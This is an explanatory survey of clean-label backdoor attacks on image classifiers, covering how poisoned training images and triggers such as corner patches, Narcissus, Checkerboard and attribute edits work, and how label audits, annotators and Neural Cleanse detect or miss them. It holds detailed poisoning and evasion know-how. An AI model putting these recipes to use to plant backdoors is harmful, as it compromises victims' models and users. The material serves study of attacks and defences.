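# Clean-label backdoor attacks that use image attributes as triggers, and the defences tried against them

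## Backdoors planted through training data

A backdoor attack on an image classifier plants a hidden rule in the model during training. The trained model classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contains a feature chosen by the attacker, the trigger, the model assigns it to a class the attacker also chose, the target class. In the earliest attacks, the trigger was a small mark in a corner of the image. Some later attacks instead use an attribute, a property that a person would recognise and could name, such as a hairstyle or a style of painting, and leave the label of every altered training picture correct. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents the main attack of this kind, called BAAT, for "backdoor attack with attribute trigger".

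### How a classifier learns, and how a backdoor gets in

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It turns the pixels of an image into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Nobody writes rules for telling a cat from a dog. The developer collects a training set, i.e. many images with a label each, and runs a procedure that adjusts the parameters step by step so that the predictions agree with the labels as closely as possible. If $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th image and its label, training looks for the parameters that minimise

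$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label. The developer then measures accuracy on further labelled images that played no part in training.

The training loss has no term for which features of a picture should matter. Whiskers help to predict "cat", so a model that responds to them has a lower loss. Responding to a white square would lower the loss just as well if every training picture with a white square were labelled "cat".

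Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, were the first to turn this into an attack. They began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen digits, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner that is dark in all the original images, and gave the copies a false label (labelling a 1 as a 5, for instance). They then added the copies to the training set and trained an ordinary small network on it. They repeated this for all 90 combinations of true digit and false label. The error rate on unaltered digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. On digits with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

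Their second test used photographs of US traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and stop signs with the square were falsely labelled as speed-limit signs. The backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, compared with 90.0% for a network with no backdoor, and it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the picture as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also trained a version of the network to give any sign with the trigger a randomly chosen wrong label. In that version, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present.

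Testing on ordinary images would not have revealed any of this, since none of those images contains the trigger.

The name BadNets now usually refers to a simplified recipe. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes it. The attacker takes some training images from other classes, stamps a white 3×3-pixel square onto the lower right corner of each, changes their labels to the target class and returns them to the training set. The victim trains on this set as normal. To use the backdoor, the attacker stamps the same square onto a new image.

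### The threat model

The original BadNets paper used a generous threat model, meaning its assumptions about what the attacker can do and know. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train a network, so the attacker could freely change the training procedure. In some of the digit experiments, they had to adjust the training settings before the attack worked. Their results therefore can't be used to judge how well an attacker would do with access to the data alone. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced the attack by injecting poisoned images into the training set, and most later work on poisoning has used this more limited approach.

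BAAT belongs to this later work. Its attacker can change some of the training images before the victim receives them, and can edit the images given to the model once it is in use. The attacker doesn't control the training or know anything about it, including the model's structure, the loss and the schedule. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, mostly assume an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training method, reasoning that most developers use the same standard ones.

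The first assumption, that the attacker can tamper with the training data, is fairly easy to grant. Developers often train on images that other people have gathered, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that an adversary with limited money could gain control of a fraction of the public datasets used for training. The last assumption, that the trigger can be presented to the trained model, deserves more attention than it usually gets. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. Poisoning the training set does the attacker no good unless somebody can later put the trigger in front of the model, either by editing a file or, as with the Post-it note, by changing the scene in front of the camera.

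*Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), compares three situations: a victim who uses somebody else's dataset, one who trains on somebody else's platform, and one who downloads a finished model. A victim who only takes in a dataset still controls everything from cleaning the data to deploying the model. An attack that succeeds against such a victim can also succeed against one who hands over more of the process, which is the main reason researchers concentrate on the dataset case.

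Backdoors differ from what NIST calls availability poisoning, which lowers a model's overall accuracy and usually shows up in ordinary performance checks. They also differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker perturbs to fool a model trained without tampering. The attacker generally has to compute that perturbation against the finished model, whereas a backdoor attacker knows the trigger in advance.

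### Notation and measures

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the original training set of $N$ labelled images and $y_t$ the target class. The attacker selects a subset $\mathcal{D}_s$ and passes each image in it through an image generator $G$, which is simply whatever operation puts the trigger in. For BadNets, $G$ stamps a square. For BAAT, $G$ is a pre-trained program that edits faces or repaints a photograph in another style. The modified images, all with the label $y_t$, form the set $\mathcal{D}_m$, and the images that the attacker left alone form $\mathcal{D}_b$. The victim receives the poisoned set

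$$\mathcal{D}_p = \mathcal{D}_m \cup \mathcal{D}_b, \qquad \mathcal{D}_m = \{(G(x),\, y_t) : (x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_s\}, \qquad \mathcal{D}_b = \mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{D}_s .$$

The poisoning rate is the number of modified images divided by the number of all images:

$$\gamma = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_s|}{|\mathcal{D}|}.$$

In this notation, the modified images replace their originals, so the poisoned set is the same size as the clean one. Some attacks, including the original BadNets, instead add modified copies and keep the originals.

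Researchers judge an attack by two percentages. Benign accuracy (BA) is the share of ordinary test images that the backdoored model classifies correctly. It means little alone, and the useful comparison is with the same kind of model trained on clean data: if BA has dropped noticeably, the victim may suspect something and discard the model. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Written as probabilities over the test images,

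$$\text{BA} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(x) = y\big], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr\big[f_\theta(G(x)) = y_t \,\big|\, y \neq y_t\big].$$

The condition $y \neq y_t$ in the second formula comes from Turner and colleagues, but not every source includes it. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that covers all test images, including those that already belong to the target class. This makes the attack look slightly more successful. For example, if a model with no backdoor has 20 equally common classes and an accuracy of 80%, and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong classes, it will assign about 1% of the images from other classes to the target class. Counting the target class's own images as well raises the figure to 5%.

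An attack success rate of 1% or 2% is not evidence of a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues treat an attack as failed if its success rate is under 20%. That threshold is a convention, but a reasonable one.

### Two distinctions

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker takes images from any class, inserts the trigger and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so that $y = y_t$ for every image in $\mathcal{D}_s$. Recent papers such as *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) make the same distinction. Turner and colleagues also require each poisoned image to appear correctly labelled to a human. Leaving the label unchanged does not guarantee this, because a heavily altered picture of a bird may no longer look like a bird.

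The other distinction concerns the trigger. A fixed trigger is the same pattern in every poisoned image. A sample-specific trigger involves pixel changes that differ from one image to the next. Li and colleagues, who built the attack known as ISSBA (invisible sample-specific backdoor attack), put this formally. If $T(G(x))$ stands for the trigger contained in the poisoned version of image $x$, the attack is sample-specific when

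$$T(G(x_i)) \neq T(G(x_j)) \quad \text{for all } x_i \neq x_j,$$

and a fixed trigger is the case in which $T(G(x))$ equals one pattern $t$ for every image. The distinction matters because many defences look for a pattern that poisoned images have in common.

*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) lists the treatment of labels and the type of trigger as separate properties of an attack, and all four combinations exist:

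| | Fixed trigger | Sample-specific trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Dirty-label** | BadNets: the same white square on every poisoned image, labels changed | ISSBA: faint noise that differs from image to image, labels changed |
| **Clean-label** | Label-consistent attack (Turner and colleagues): the same corner pattern on target-class images that the attacker has first made harder to classify | BAAT: a chosen attribute value, such as a hairstyle, given to target-class images |

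The table lists BAAT as sample-specific because its pixel changes differ from image to image, even though the attribute it uses as a trigger stays the same. In the main experiment on faces, every poisoned photograph shows a person with purple hair in a "hi-top" cut, but the pixels that the editing program has to change depend on the shape of the head, the pose, the lighting and the original hair. Li and colleagues wrote the formal definition with added noise in mind, and it fits BAAT only if "trigger" means the pixel changes. Other researchers accept the classification. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, describe BAAT's poisoned images as both sample-specific and label-consistent. Their own attack belongs with the label-consistent attack, as it adds a fixed checkerboard pattern to images of the target class.

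### Counting the poisoned images

Poisoning percentages in this literature can be misleading because papers sometimes give them as a share of the whole training set and sometimes as a share of the target class. In a clean-label attack, these two percentages differ greatly.

Zhu and colleagues tested BAAT on 8,000 training photographs of 20 people, with 400 of each person. They altered 320 photographs of one person, which is 80% of the target class and 4% of the training set. Their other test used 50,000 training images of everyday subjects, with 500 in each of 100 classes. They altered 400 images of one class, which is again 80% of the target class but 0.8% of the training set.

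When all classes are the same size, the general rule is

$$\gamma = \frac{q}{K},$$

where $q$ is the poisoned share of the target class and $K$ the number of classes. Since $q$ cannot exceed 100%, a clean-label attacker can never poison more than $1/K$ of the set, i.e. 5% of the photographs of people and 1% of the everyday images. Dirty-label attackers face no such ceiling. In the main experiments on ISSBA, Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes. That is 10,000 images, or twenty times as many as the target class contained. For this reason Zhu and colleagues gave the dirty-label attacks in their comparison the same number of poisoned images as the clean-label ones.

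An attacker can thus alter most of a class while the poisoning rate stays low. How hard that is depends on where the victim got the data. Altering 80% of one person's pictures may be easy if a single contributor supplied them all, but it would be very hard if they came from hundreds of unconnected websites. Some recent clean-label attacks need much less. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images in ten equal classes, Yang and colleagues poisoned 20 images, or 0.04% of the set and 0.4% of the target class. On a 100-class selection from the ImageNet collection, they poisoned 520 images. They report a poisoning rate of 0.4%, which is roughly 40% of the target class if the classes are about equal in size.

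## Why attackers leave labels unchanged

The simplest way to look for tampering in a training set is to have a person check whether each image matches its label. Poisoned images from a dirty-label attack such as BadNets fail this check. For example, if the attacker stamps a square on a picture of a cat and changes its label to "dog", the picture still shows a cat. Making the trigger fainter doesn't help the attacker, because the label still doesn't match the picture. If the attacker instead alters a picture of a dog and keeps the label "dog", the label is correct and the image passes the check.

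Developers have reason to check labels even when they don't suspect an attack, because annotators make mistakes. A check that removes those mistakes will also remove dirty-label poisons.

### Label checks by machine

Few people will look through 50,000 images, so it makes sense for a program to pick out the suspicious ones first. Turner and colleagues tried a crude version of this. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean and computed its loss on every image in a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were dirty-label poisons. The usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the image's label. A cat labelled "dog" might get $p = 0.02$ and a loss of 3.9, while a dog labelled "dog" might get $p = 0.9$ and a loss of 0.1. Wrongly labelled images therefore tend to have higher losses. Among the 300 or so images with the highest loss, they found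 about 20 of the poisons, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

Deleting those 20 images would probably not have stopped the attack, because about 75 dirty-label images were enough to plant the backdoor in another of their experiments. But a victim who finds 20 pictures of different things, all with the same wrong label and the same mark in the corner, knows that somebody has tampered with the data.

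Later checks are far more thorough. In *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT wrote questions to go with each label. For "airplane", one question was whether the object is designed for flying. A second model answered the questions from the image, and VDC discarded the image if fewer than half of the answers fitted the label. On CIFAR-10 with 4,500 dirty-label poisons, VDC caught an average of 99.91% of the poisons across six attacks. It also discarded 2.75% of the clean images, or about 1,250. Models trained on the remaining images had an average attack success rate of 1.63%, compared with 98% without the check.

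One of the six attacks was ISSBA, whose faint noise differs from image to image, and the program caught 99.91% of its poisoned images too. A sample-specific trigger can defeat a defence that looks for a shared pattern, but a label check doesn't look for one. Zhu and colleagues identified this vulnerability to label checks in earlier sample-specific attacks and designed BAAT to avoid it. The *VDC* paper lists clean-label attacks as a limitation of its method, because an altered picture of an aeroplane still shows something designed for flying and so matches its label.

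Other work also treats dirty-label and clean-label attacks separately. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to find labels that don't fit. For clean-label poisons, it instead uses unusually high confidence in the model trained on the suspect data. Abbasi and colleagues recommend label audits for dirty-label attacks and other tools for clean-label ones.

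Automated checks can still miss wrong labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studied an attack that changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 without altering any images. The paper's check uses a neural network's internal features to find the images most similar to a given image, then counts how many have a different label. The check's score is the probability that it ranks a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For an attack that relabels dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546 with features from the model trained on the poisoned labels, and 0.967 with features from a public image model not trained on those labels. The first model had already learned to fit the wrong labels, so its features did little to distinguish them from right ones.

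An image with the right label can still fail a machine check, because some clean-label attacks push the image's internal features towards another class while hardly changing how it looks. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a check based on similar images as a strong baseline against clean-label attacks. Leaving the label unchanged therefore protects the attacker best against checks of what the image visibly shows.

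### The argument for clean labels

Turner and colleagues based their case on a defence that combines a filter with human inspection. An attacker could perhaps refine a dirty-label attack until it got past the loss ranking, but the poisoned images would still be outliers, so a better filter might well flag them for a person to check. That person would notice a cat labelled "dog" but would not be alerted by a plausible dog. Turner and colleagues concluded that an attack can stay hidden only if its images look correctly labelled to a human inspector.

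This argument applies only if the victim inspects the training data. If a developer trains on scraped images without checking them, clean labels hide the attack no better than wrong labels would.

Clean-label attacks can be useful when the attacker has no control over the labels. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) named the clean-label attack in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Their attack was not a backdoor, because it had no trigger and made the model misclassify one particular test image. But they pointed out that an attacker could leave poisoned pictures on the web, wait for a data-collecting program to pick them up and let somebody else label them. A dirty-label attack can't work this way, because an annotator who sees a cat with a square in the corner will label it "cat", and the model will then learn from that picture that the square does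 not mean "dog".

In one test of a clean-label attack, the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network to tell dogs from fish. A single poisoned image was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials. When the victim retrained every layer, the attack needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded in at most 60% of cases.

### What professional annotators caught and missed

Turner and colleagues judged for themselves whether their poisoned images looked right. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, ran a larger test with outside annotators. Many defences need a small set of images known to be clean, and they tested whether people could identify such a set. The paper's main contribution is a method for doing this automatically.

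Forty-eight professional annotators from three data-labelling companies checked image sets poisoned by 16 attacks. Each attack had its own set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. Three annotators inspected each set, and nobody saw more than one, so experience with one attack could not help with another. The annotators saw each image with its label and had to decide whether the image was clean and consistent with the label.

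Zeng and colleagues sorted the attacks by what the attacker changes: the label, the image (which they call the features), or both.

| What the attacker changes | Attacks | Annotators | Poisoned images missed | Precision of the images passed as clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 3 | 8.33% | about 99.0% |
| Label and image | 10 | 30 | 10.8% | about 98.7% |
| Image only | 5 | 15 | over 86% | about 90% |

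Precision here means the share of images passed as clean that really were clean. The figures in the table follow from the miss rates if the annotators wrongly flagged clean images equally often in all three groups. Their overall false alarm rate was 9.13%, so given 900 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, an annotator would pass about 818 of the clean images. For label-only attacks, the annotator would also pass about 8 poisoned images, for a precision of 818 out of 826, or 99.0%. For image-only attacks, at least 86 poisoned images would pass, so precision would fall to about 90%, the same as without any inspection.

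Zeng and colleagues compare the 86% miss rate with random guessing, which would miss about 90%. The annotators' false-alarm rate is a slightly more precise baseline. They flagged 9.13% of the clean images and just under 14% of the image-only poisons, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but not well enough to be of practical use.

A reference set that is 99% clean may not be clean enough. One defence that Zeng and colleagues tested caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it had 100 clean images to work from, but only 3.11% after they replaced one of the 100 with a poisoned image.

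Han and colleagues write that the study covered 16 attacks with 48 annotators, and that annotators missed over 86% of the image-only poisons. All three numbers match the original, but the 86% comes from only five of the attacks and therefore from 15 of the annotators. The label-only result is based on even less data, from one attack and three annotators.

The five image-only attacks, which also have a lot in common, were the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, Hidden Trigger, and three versions of Narcissus. The basic version of Narcissus changes no pixel by more than 16 of its 255 brightness levels. Zeng and colleagues attribute the poor result to the small size of the changes, which leave the picture's overall content as it was. By contrast, an attribute trigger such as purple hair in a hi-top cut is easy to see, and a viewer might take it for the person's real hairstyle or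 find it odd. The study included no poisoned images of that kind, so its 86% can't be used to predict whether BAAT's images would pass inspection.

The CIFAR-10 pictures were also tiny, at 32 by 32 pixels. Zeng and colleagues note that they tested no other dataset and that resolution may affect what people notice. The images in the BAAT experiments have 16 times as many pixels. The annotators also judged whether each image was clean. A person who saw all the photographs of one class side by side might spot a hairstyle that most of them share, even if no single photograph looked suspicious.

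Inspection may be harder when the training images come from an image generator. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* that such images unavoidably contain flaws, which make a trigger harder to identify.

### The price of clean labels

A dirty-label attacker who wants a face-recognition model to identify strangers as Tom can use photographs of anybody, but a clean-label attacker needs photographs of Tom. The size of the target class therefore limits how many images a clean-label attacker can poison, and a rare class has few.

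The attacker has to leave some images of the target class unaltered so that the model still learns what the class normally looks like. When Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of one CIFAR-10 class, the model came to rely entirely on the trigger to recognise that class and misclassified its ordinary images. On a test set with ten equal classes, this would lower benign accuracy by roughly nine percentage points, which a victim would almost certainly notice. Poisoning a quarter of the class or less had no apparent effect on accuracy.

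Each clean-label poison is also less effective than a dirty-label one. When a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", the trigger is the only thing it shares with other pictures labelled "dog", so the model can easily reduce its loss by learning the trigger. If the picture shows a dog, the model can get the label right without the trigger. Turner and colleagues measured the difference by restricting the ordinary BadNets attack to images of the target class. The dirty-label version had needed about 75 poisoned images, but even with 1,250, a quarter of the target class, the clean-label version's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

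The attacker thus faces a trade-off between passing the loss filter and getting the model to learn the trigger. An altered dog image passes the filter because a classifier can easily recognise the dog, but this also lets the model fit the image with little reliance on the trigger. To succeed, a clean-label attack has to make the model learn the trigger despite the presence of ground-truth features, which are those that actually identify an image's class.

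## How clean-label attacks make a fixed trigger learnable

A classifier learns most from the images it gets wrong, and this works against an attacker who leaves the labels correct. For the loss $-\ln p$ described earlier, the derivative with respect to the labelled class's score $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = p - 1 .$$

The further this derivative is from zero, the more a training step changes the parameters. If a model has learned from clean pictures what dogs look like, it might give a poisoned dog picture $p = 0.98$ from the dog alone. The derivative is then only −0.02, so the step barely links the trigger to the label "dog". If the dog were harder to recognise and $p$ were 0.2, the derivative would be −0.8, forty times as large.

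Zhu and colleagues tested how much ground-truth features can be damaged before they stop being useful. They used their 100-class set of everyday images and two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Before training, they added an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels that pushes a model towards a wrong answer, to every training image. They computed these perturbations against a model that relies mostly on ground-truth features, so that those features would be damaged most. They then measured accuracy on ordinary test images.

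| Largest change to any pixel | VGG-16 accuracy | ResNet-18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.04% | 79.82% |
| 4/255 | 84.74% | 78.06% |
| 8/255 | 83.94% | 75.66% |
| 12/255 | 80.80% | 70.44% |
| 16/255 | 76.72% | 64.82% |

Even with the largest perturbation, both networks stayed far above the 1% expected from guessing. A trigger therefore has to compete with features that remain useful when every training picture is perturbed. But the test may overstate how useful those features are. The accuracies without perturbation are identical to those in the paper's main experiment, where the networks were pretrained on the full ImageNet collection. If they were pretrained here too, some of the remaining accuracy came from clean pictures they had seen earlier.

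### Making the image harder to recognise

The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues damages the ground-truth features of the poisoned images only. The attacker needs a surrogate model, $f_{\text{sur}}$, that can already classify such images. For each chosen image $x$ of the target class $y_t$, the attacker looks for a nearby image on which the surrogate has the highest possible loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x'),\, y_t\big).$$

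The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough that a person still sees a dog. The attacker changes the image in 100 small steps that raise the loss, and brings it back within the limit whenever a step goes past it. The attacker then adds the trigger, a small black-and-white corner pattern, and leaves the label unchanged.

With 75 poisoned images, or 1.5% of the target class, this attack had a success rate above 50% for half of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Without the perturbations, the attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 images.

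Turner and colleagues also tested their explanation for the attack's success by measuring the model's loss on 300 poisoned pictures of cars during training. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. Without the trigger, the loss on the same pictures stayed high throughout training. The model was using the trigger to fit these pictures and had not learned to recognise the cars in them.

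Erasing the ground-truth features works less well than adding features of a wrong class. Turner and colleagues also tried using an image generator to move each picture a fifth of the way towards a different class. This was less effective than adversarial perturbation, and they suggest that the blended pictures were too blurry to contain clear features of any class. The model can classify such a picture with only a weak link between the trigger and the label, but when the attacker uses the backdoor, the trigger has to outweigh a clear picture of, say, a cat. Adversarial perturbations add features of a wrong class, so the model has to learn a link strong enough to outweigh them. An experiment with random noise fits this explanation, since a little noise made the attack stronger and a lot made it weaker.

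Developers usually train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of their images, which made a trigger in one corner almost useless until Turner and colleagues repeated it in all four corners. They also found that an attacker can put a faint trigger in the training images and use a much stronger one to attack the trained model. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength version succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

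### Two weaknesses of the label-consistent attack

The perturbation exploits the surrogate's errors, which the victim's model may not share. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by poisoning 8% of the training set (80% of the target class), with VGG-16 as the surrogate. The attack success rate was 86.99% when the victim also trained a VGG-16, but fell to 65.78% when the victim trained a ResNet-18 on the same poisoned images.

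Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between surrogate and victim. But they give no result for a ResNet-18 victim with a ResNet-18 surrogate, so part of the gap of 21 percentage points could be because this backdoor is harder to plant in a ResNet-18. Turner and colleagues kept the victim's architecture the same and switched to a VGG-style surrogate trained on a different dataset. This also weakened the attack, although it still did much better than an attack with no perturbations. A mismatch therefore seems to weaken the attack, but it does not stop it.

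The other weakness is the trigger. Zhu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches a trained model for a small pattern that makes it assign images of every class to the same class. The recovered pattern closely resembled the real corner trigger. They take this as evidence that clean-label attacks with a fixed trigger are easy for a machine to detect, but the results for larger triggers below show that this conclusion is too broad.

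### Choosing images that are already hard

Some pictures of dogs are naturally hard to recognise because the dog is half hidden or in an odd pose. In 2023, Gao and colleagues proposed that a clean-label attacker could poison only these hard images. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gao and colleagues measured difficulty in three ways, all by training a surrogate model: the loss on an image, the size of the gradient it produces, and the number of "forgetting events". A forgetting event occurs when the surrogate classifies an image correctly and then gets it wrong later in training.

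*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares these measures on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training set (500 images) poisoned. It adds a measure that also depends on which classes the surrogate confuses an image with, favouring images mistaken for many different classes over those always mistaken for the same one. The table gives attack success rates for three triggers: a corner patch, a faint picture laid over the whole image, and a reduction in the number of shades of blue.

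| How the attacker chose the images | Corner patch | Faint overlay | Fewer shades of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 37.24% | 53.41% | 1.37% |
| Highest loss | 52.71% | 59.43% | 28.02% |
| Largest gradient | 52.56% | 58.45% | 38.26% |
| Most forgetting events | 71.74% | 71.05% | 74.39% |
| Forgetting events and variety of confusions | 82.13% | 84.88% | 82.54% |

In the last column, the choice of images alone turned a complete failure into a successful attack. The bottom row somewhat overstates how well the measure works, because Wu and colleagues tried four weightings of it and the table shows the best one for each trigger. With one of the other weightings, the corner patch did slightly worse than with forgetting events alone.

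To count forgetting events, the attacker has to train a surrogate on images of every class. A person who supplies photographs of only one class can't do this. Nguyen and colleagues therefore replaced the surrogate with a public model that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its features. If $z_i$ is the list for image $x_i$, the distance between two images is

$$d(x_i, x_j) = 1 - \frac{z_i^{\top} z_j}{\|z_i\|\,\|z_j\|},$$

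and the difficulty score of an image is its average distance from the 50 most similar images in the target class. The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores, which are the oddest members of the class. This involves no training and no images from other classes.

On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues poisoned 250 images, or 5% of the target class, with a corner patch. The success rate against a ResNet-18 was 30.81% with randomly chosen images and 86% to 90% with the most unusual ones, depending on the public model used. On a set of German traffic signs, choosing unusual images raised the success rate only from 5.72% to 10.37% at best. Poisoning 20% of the target class raised the best result to 21.33%. Choosing such images usually helps, but it doesn't reliably make a weak trigger work.

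How well the random baseline works also depends a good deal on the set-up. With a corner patch on 1,000 randomly chosen images, Nguyen and colleagues reached 78.28%, whereas the same kind of attack mostly failed for Turner and colleagues even with more images. Nguyen and colleagues tested a single target class, and the papers differ in other ways, including the network.

Hard images are riskier for the attacker to use because they tend to have high losses even before poisoning. A filter that ranks images by loss would be more likely to pass them to a human inspector, who might notice a visible patch even though the labels look right.

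### Designing a stronger trigger

A corner patch is unrelated to the target class, so the model has to learn the link from scratch. The attacker can instead compute a trigger that a surrogate model already associates with the class. A targeted universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that pushes a model's prediction towards a chosen class on almost any image. According to Zhu and colleagues, an earlier clean-label attack they call TUAP uses such a pattern instead of the handmade patch.

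Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, compute the trigger from the target class's own images. They look for the pattern $\delta$ that makes the surrogate most confident that these images belong to the class they really do belong to:

$$\delta^{*} = \underset{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min} \sum_{(x,\,y_t) \in \mathcal{D}_t} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x + \delta),\, y_t\big),$$

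where $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the set of target-class images and $\varepsilon$ is usually 16/255. This is almost the reverse of the label-consistent attack, which raises the surrogate's loss on the poisoned images. The result is a kind of concentrated "birdness" that the attacker can add to any picture. To obtain a surrogate without access to the victim's other classes, Zeng and colleagues train one on public images of other things and then briefly train it further on the target class.

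With 25 poisoned bird pictures, 0.05% of CIFAR-10, the Narcissus attack had a success rate of 97.36%. In the same test, the label-consistent attack reached 3.21% and a clean-label corner patch 2.60%. On 12,454 photographs of public figures, Narcissus reached 99.89% with three poisoned images. In all these tests, the attacker made the Narcissus trigger three times stronger when using the backdoor than in the training images.

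Narcissus avoids both weaknesses that Zhu and colleagues found in the label-consistent attack. Zeng and colleagues tried all nine combinations of three surrogate and three victim architectures, and the success rate was between 82% and 100%. The most accurate surrogate gave the best results with every victim, even when their architectures differed. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the trigger pointing towards the middle of the target class. That direction depends mainly on the class's own images and less on where a particular model draws the boundary with other classes.

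Neural Cleanse also failed to flag any class in a model with the Narcissus backdoor. It searches for a trigger that covers a small part of the image, but the Narcissus trigger covers all of it. Its success against the label-consistent attack is therefore better evidence that it can detect corner patches than that it can detect fixed triggers in general.

### A trigger from a formula

Narcissus still needs a surrogate and a thousand rounds of optimisation. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues showed that an attacker needs neither. Their Checkerboard trigger brightens and darkens alternate pixels by the same amount. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a change of at most 10/255 per pixel, the attack success rate was 95.72%. With one poisoned image, it was 74.41%. An unpoisoned model assigned only 5.20% of images with the pattern to the target class, so nearly all of the effect comes from the poisoning.

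The pattern comes from a statistical argument. Adding the same pattern $\delta$ to every image at strength $\alpha$ shifts all of them in one direction. The shift is easy to tell apart from natural differences between images if ordinary images vary little in that direction. Making the whole picture brighter would be a poor trigger, for instance, because photographs differ widely in brightness anyway. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pixel values, which records how they vary together, a standard measure of separation is

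$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta .$$

The attacker doesn't know $\Sigma$, so Yang and colleagues replace it with a general assumption that neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. They also use the same pattern for red, green and blue. If $g_i$ is the value of the pattern at pixel $i$, between −1 and 1, the attacker then has to maximise

$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_i g_i^2 ,$$

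with $\lambda$ and $\beta$ positive. Each squared difference is at most 4, which it reaches when one pixel is 1 and its neighbour is −1. In a checkerboard, this holds for every pair of horizontal or vertical neighbours at once, and every $g_i^2$ has its maximum value of 1. No other pattern does as well, apart from the same checkerboard with its signs reversed.

This proves that the checkerboard stands out most under the stated assumption, but the evidence that a neural network will learn it is experimental. At the same strength and with the same number of poisoned images, random noise had a success rate of 0.64% and a checkerboard of 2×2-pixel squares had 33.93%. A pattern that Yang and colleagues computed from all 50,000 training images looked much like the checkerboard and reached 93.48%, so relying on the general assumption did not make the attack less successful here.

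### Do clean-label attacks need heavy optimisation?

SIG, a clean-label attack from 2019, adds a fixed wave pattern to target-class images and needs no surrogate, although Zhu and colleagues present the need for one as a general limitation of existing clean-label attacks. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, SIG had a success rate of 92.5% in tests by Yang and colleagues and 60.54% in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. With 20 images, Yang and colleagues measured 0.36%. Optimisation seemed necessary mainly when the attacker could poison very few images, but Checkerboard now succeeds in that situation without it. Generating Checkerboard's poisoned images takes less than a tenth of a second, whereas attacks that rely on surrogates or optimisation generally take between a thousand and a hundred thousand seconds.

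Yang and colleagues' direct comparison is weak evidence that Checkerboard is better than a well-tuned Narcissus, though this doesn't affect Checkerboard's own success rate. They report a success rate of 0.53% for Narcissus with 20 images, whereas its inventors obtained 97.36% with 25. Some of the difference must come from the settings, since Yang and colleagues used a fainter trigger and did not strengthen it afterwards. But even with 500 images and what they describe as the published settings, they measured only 50.1%, and they don't explain why this is so far below the original result.

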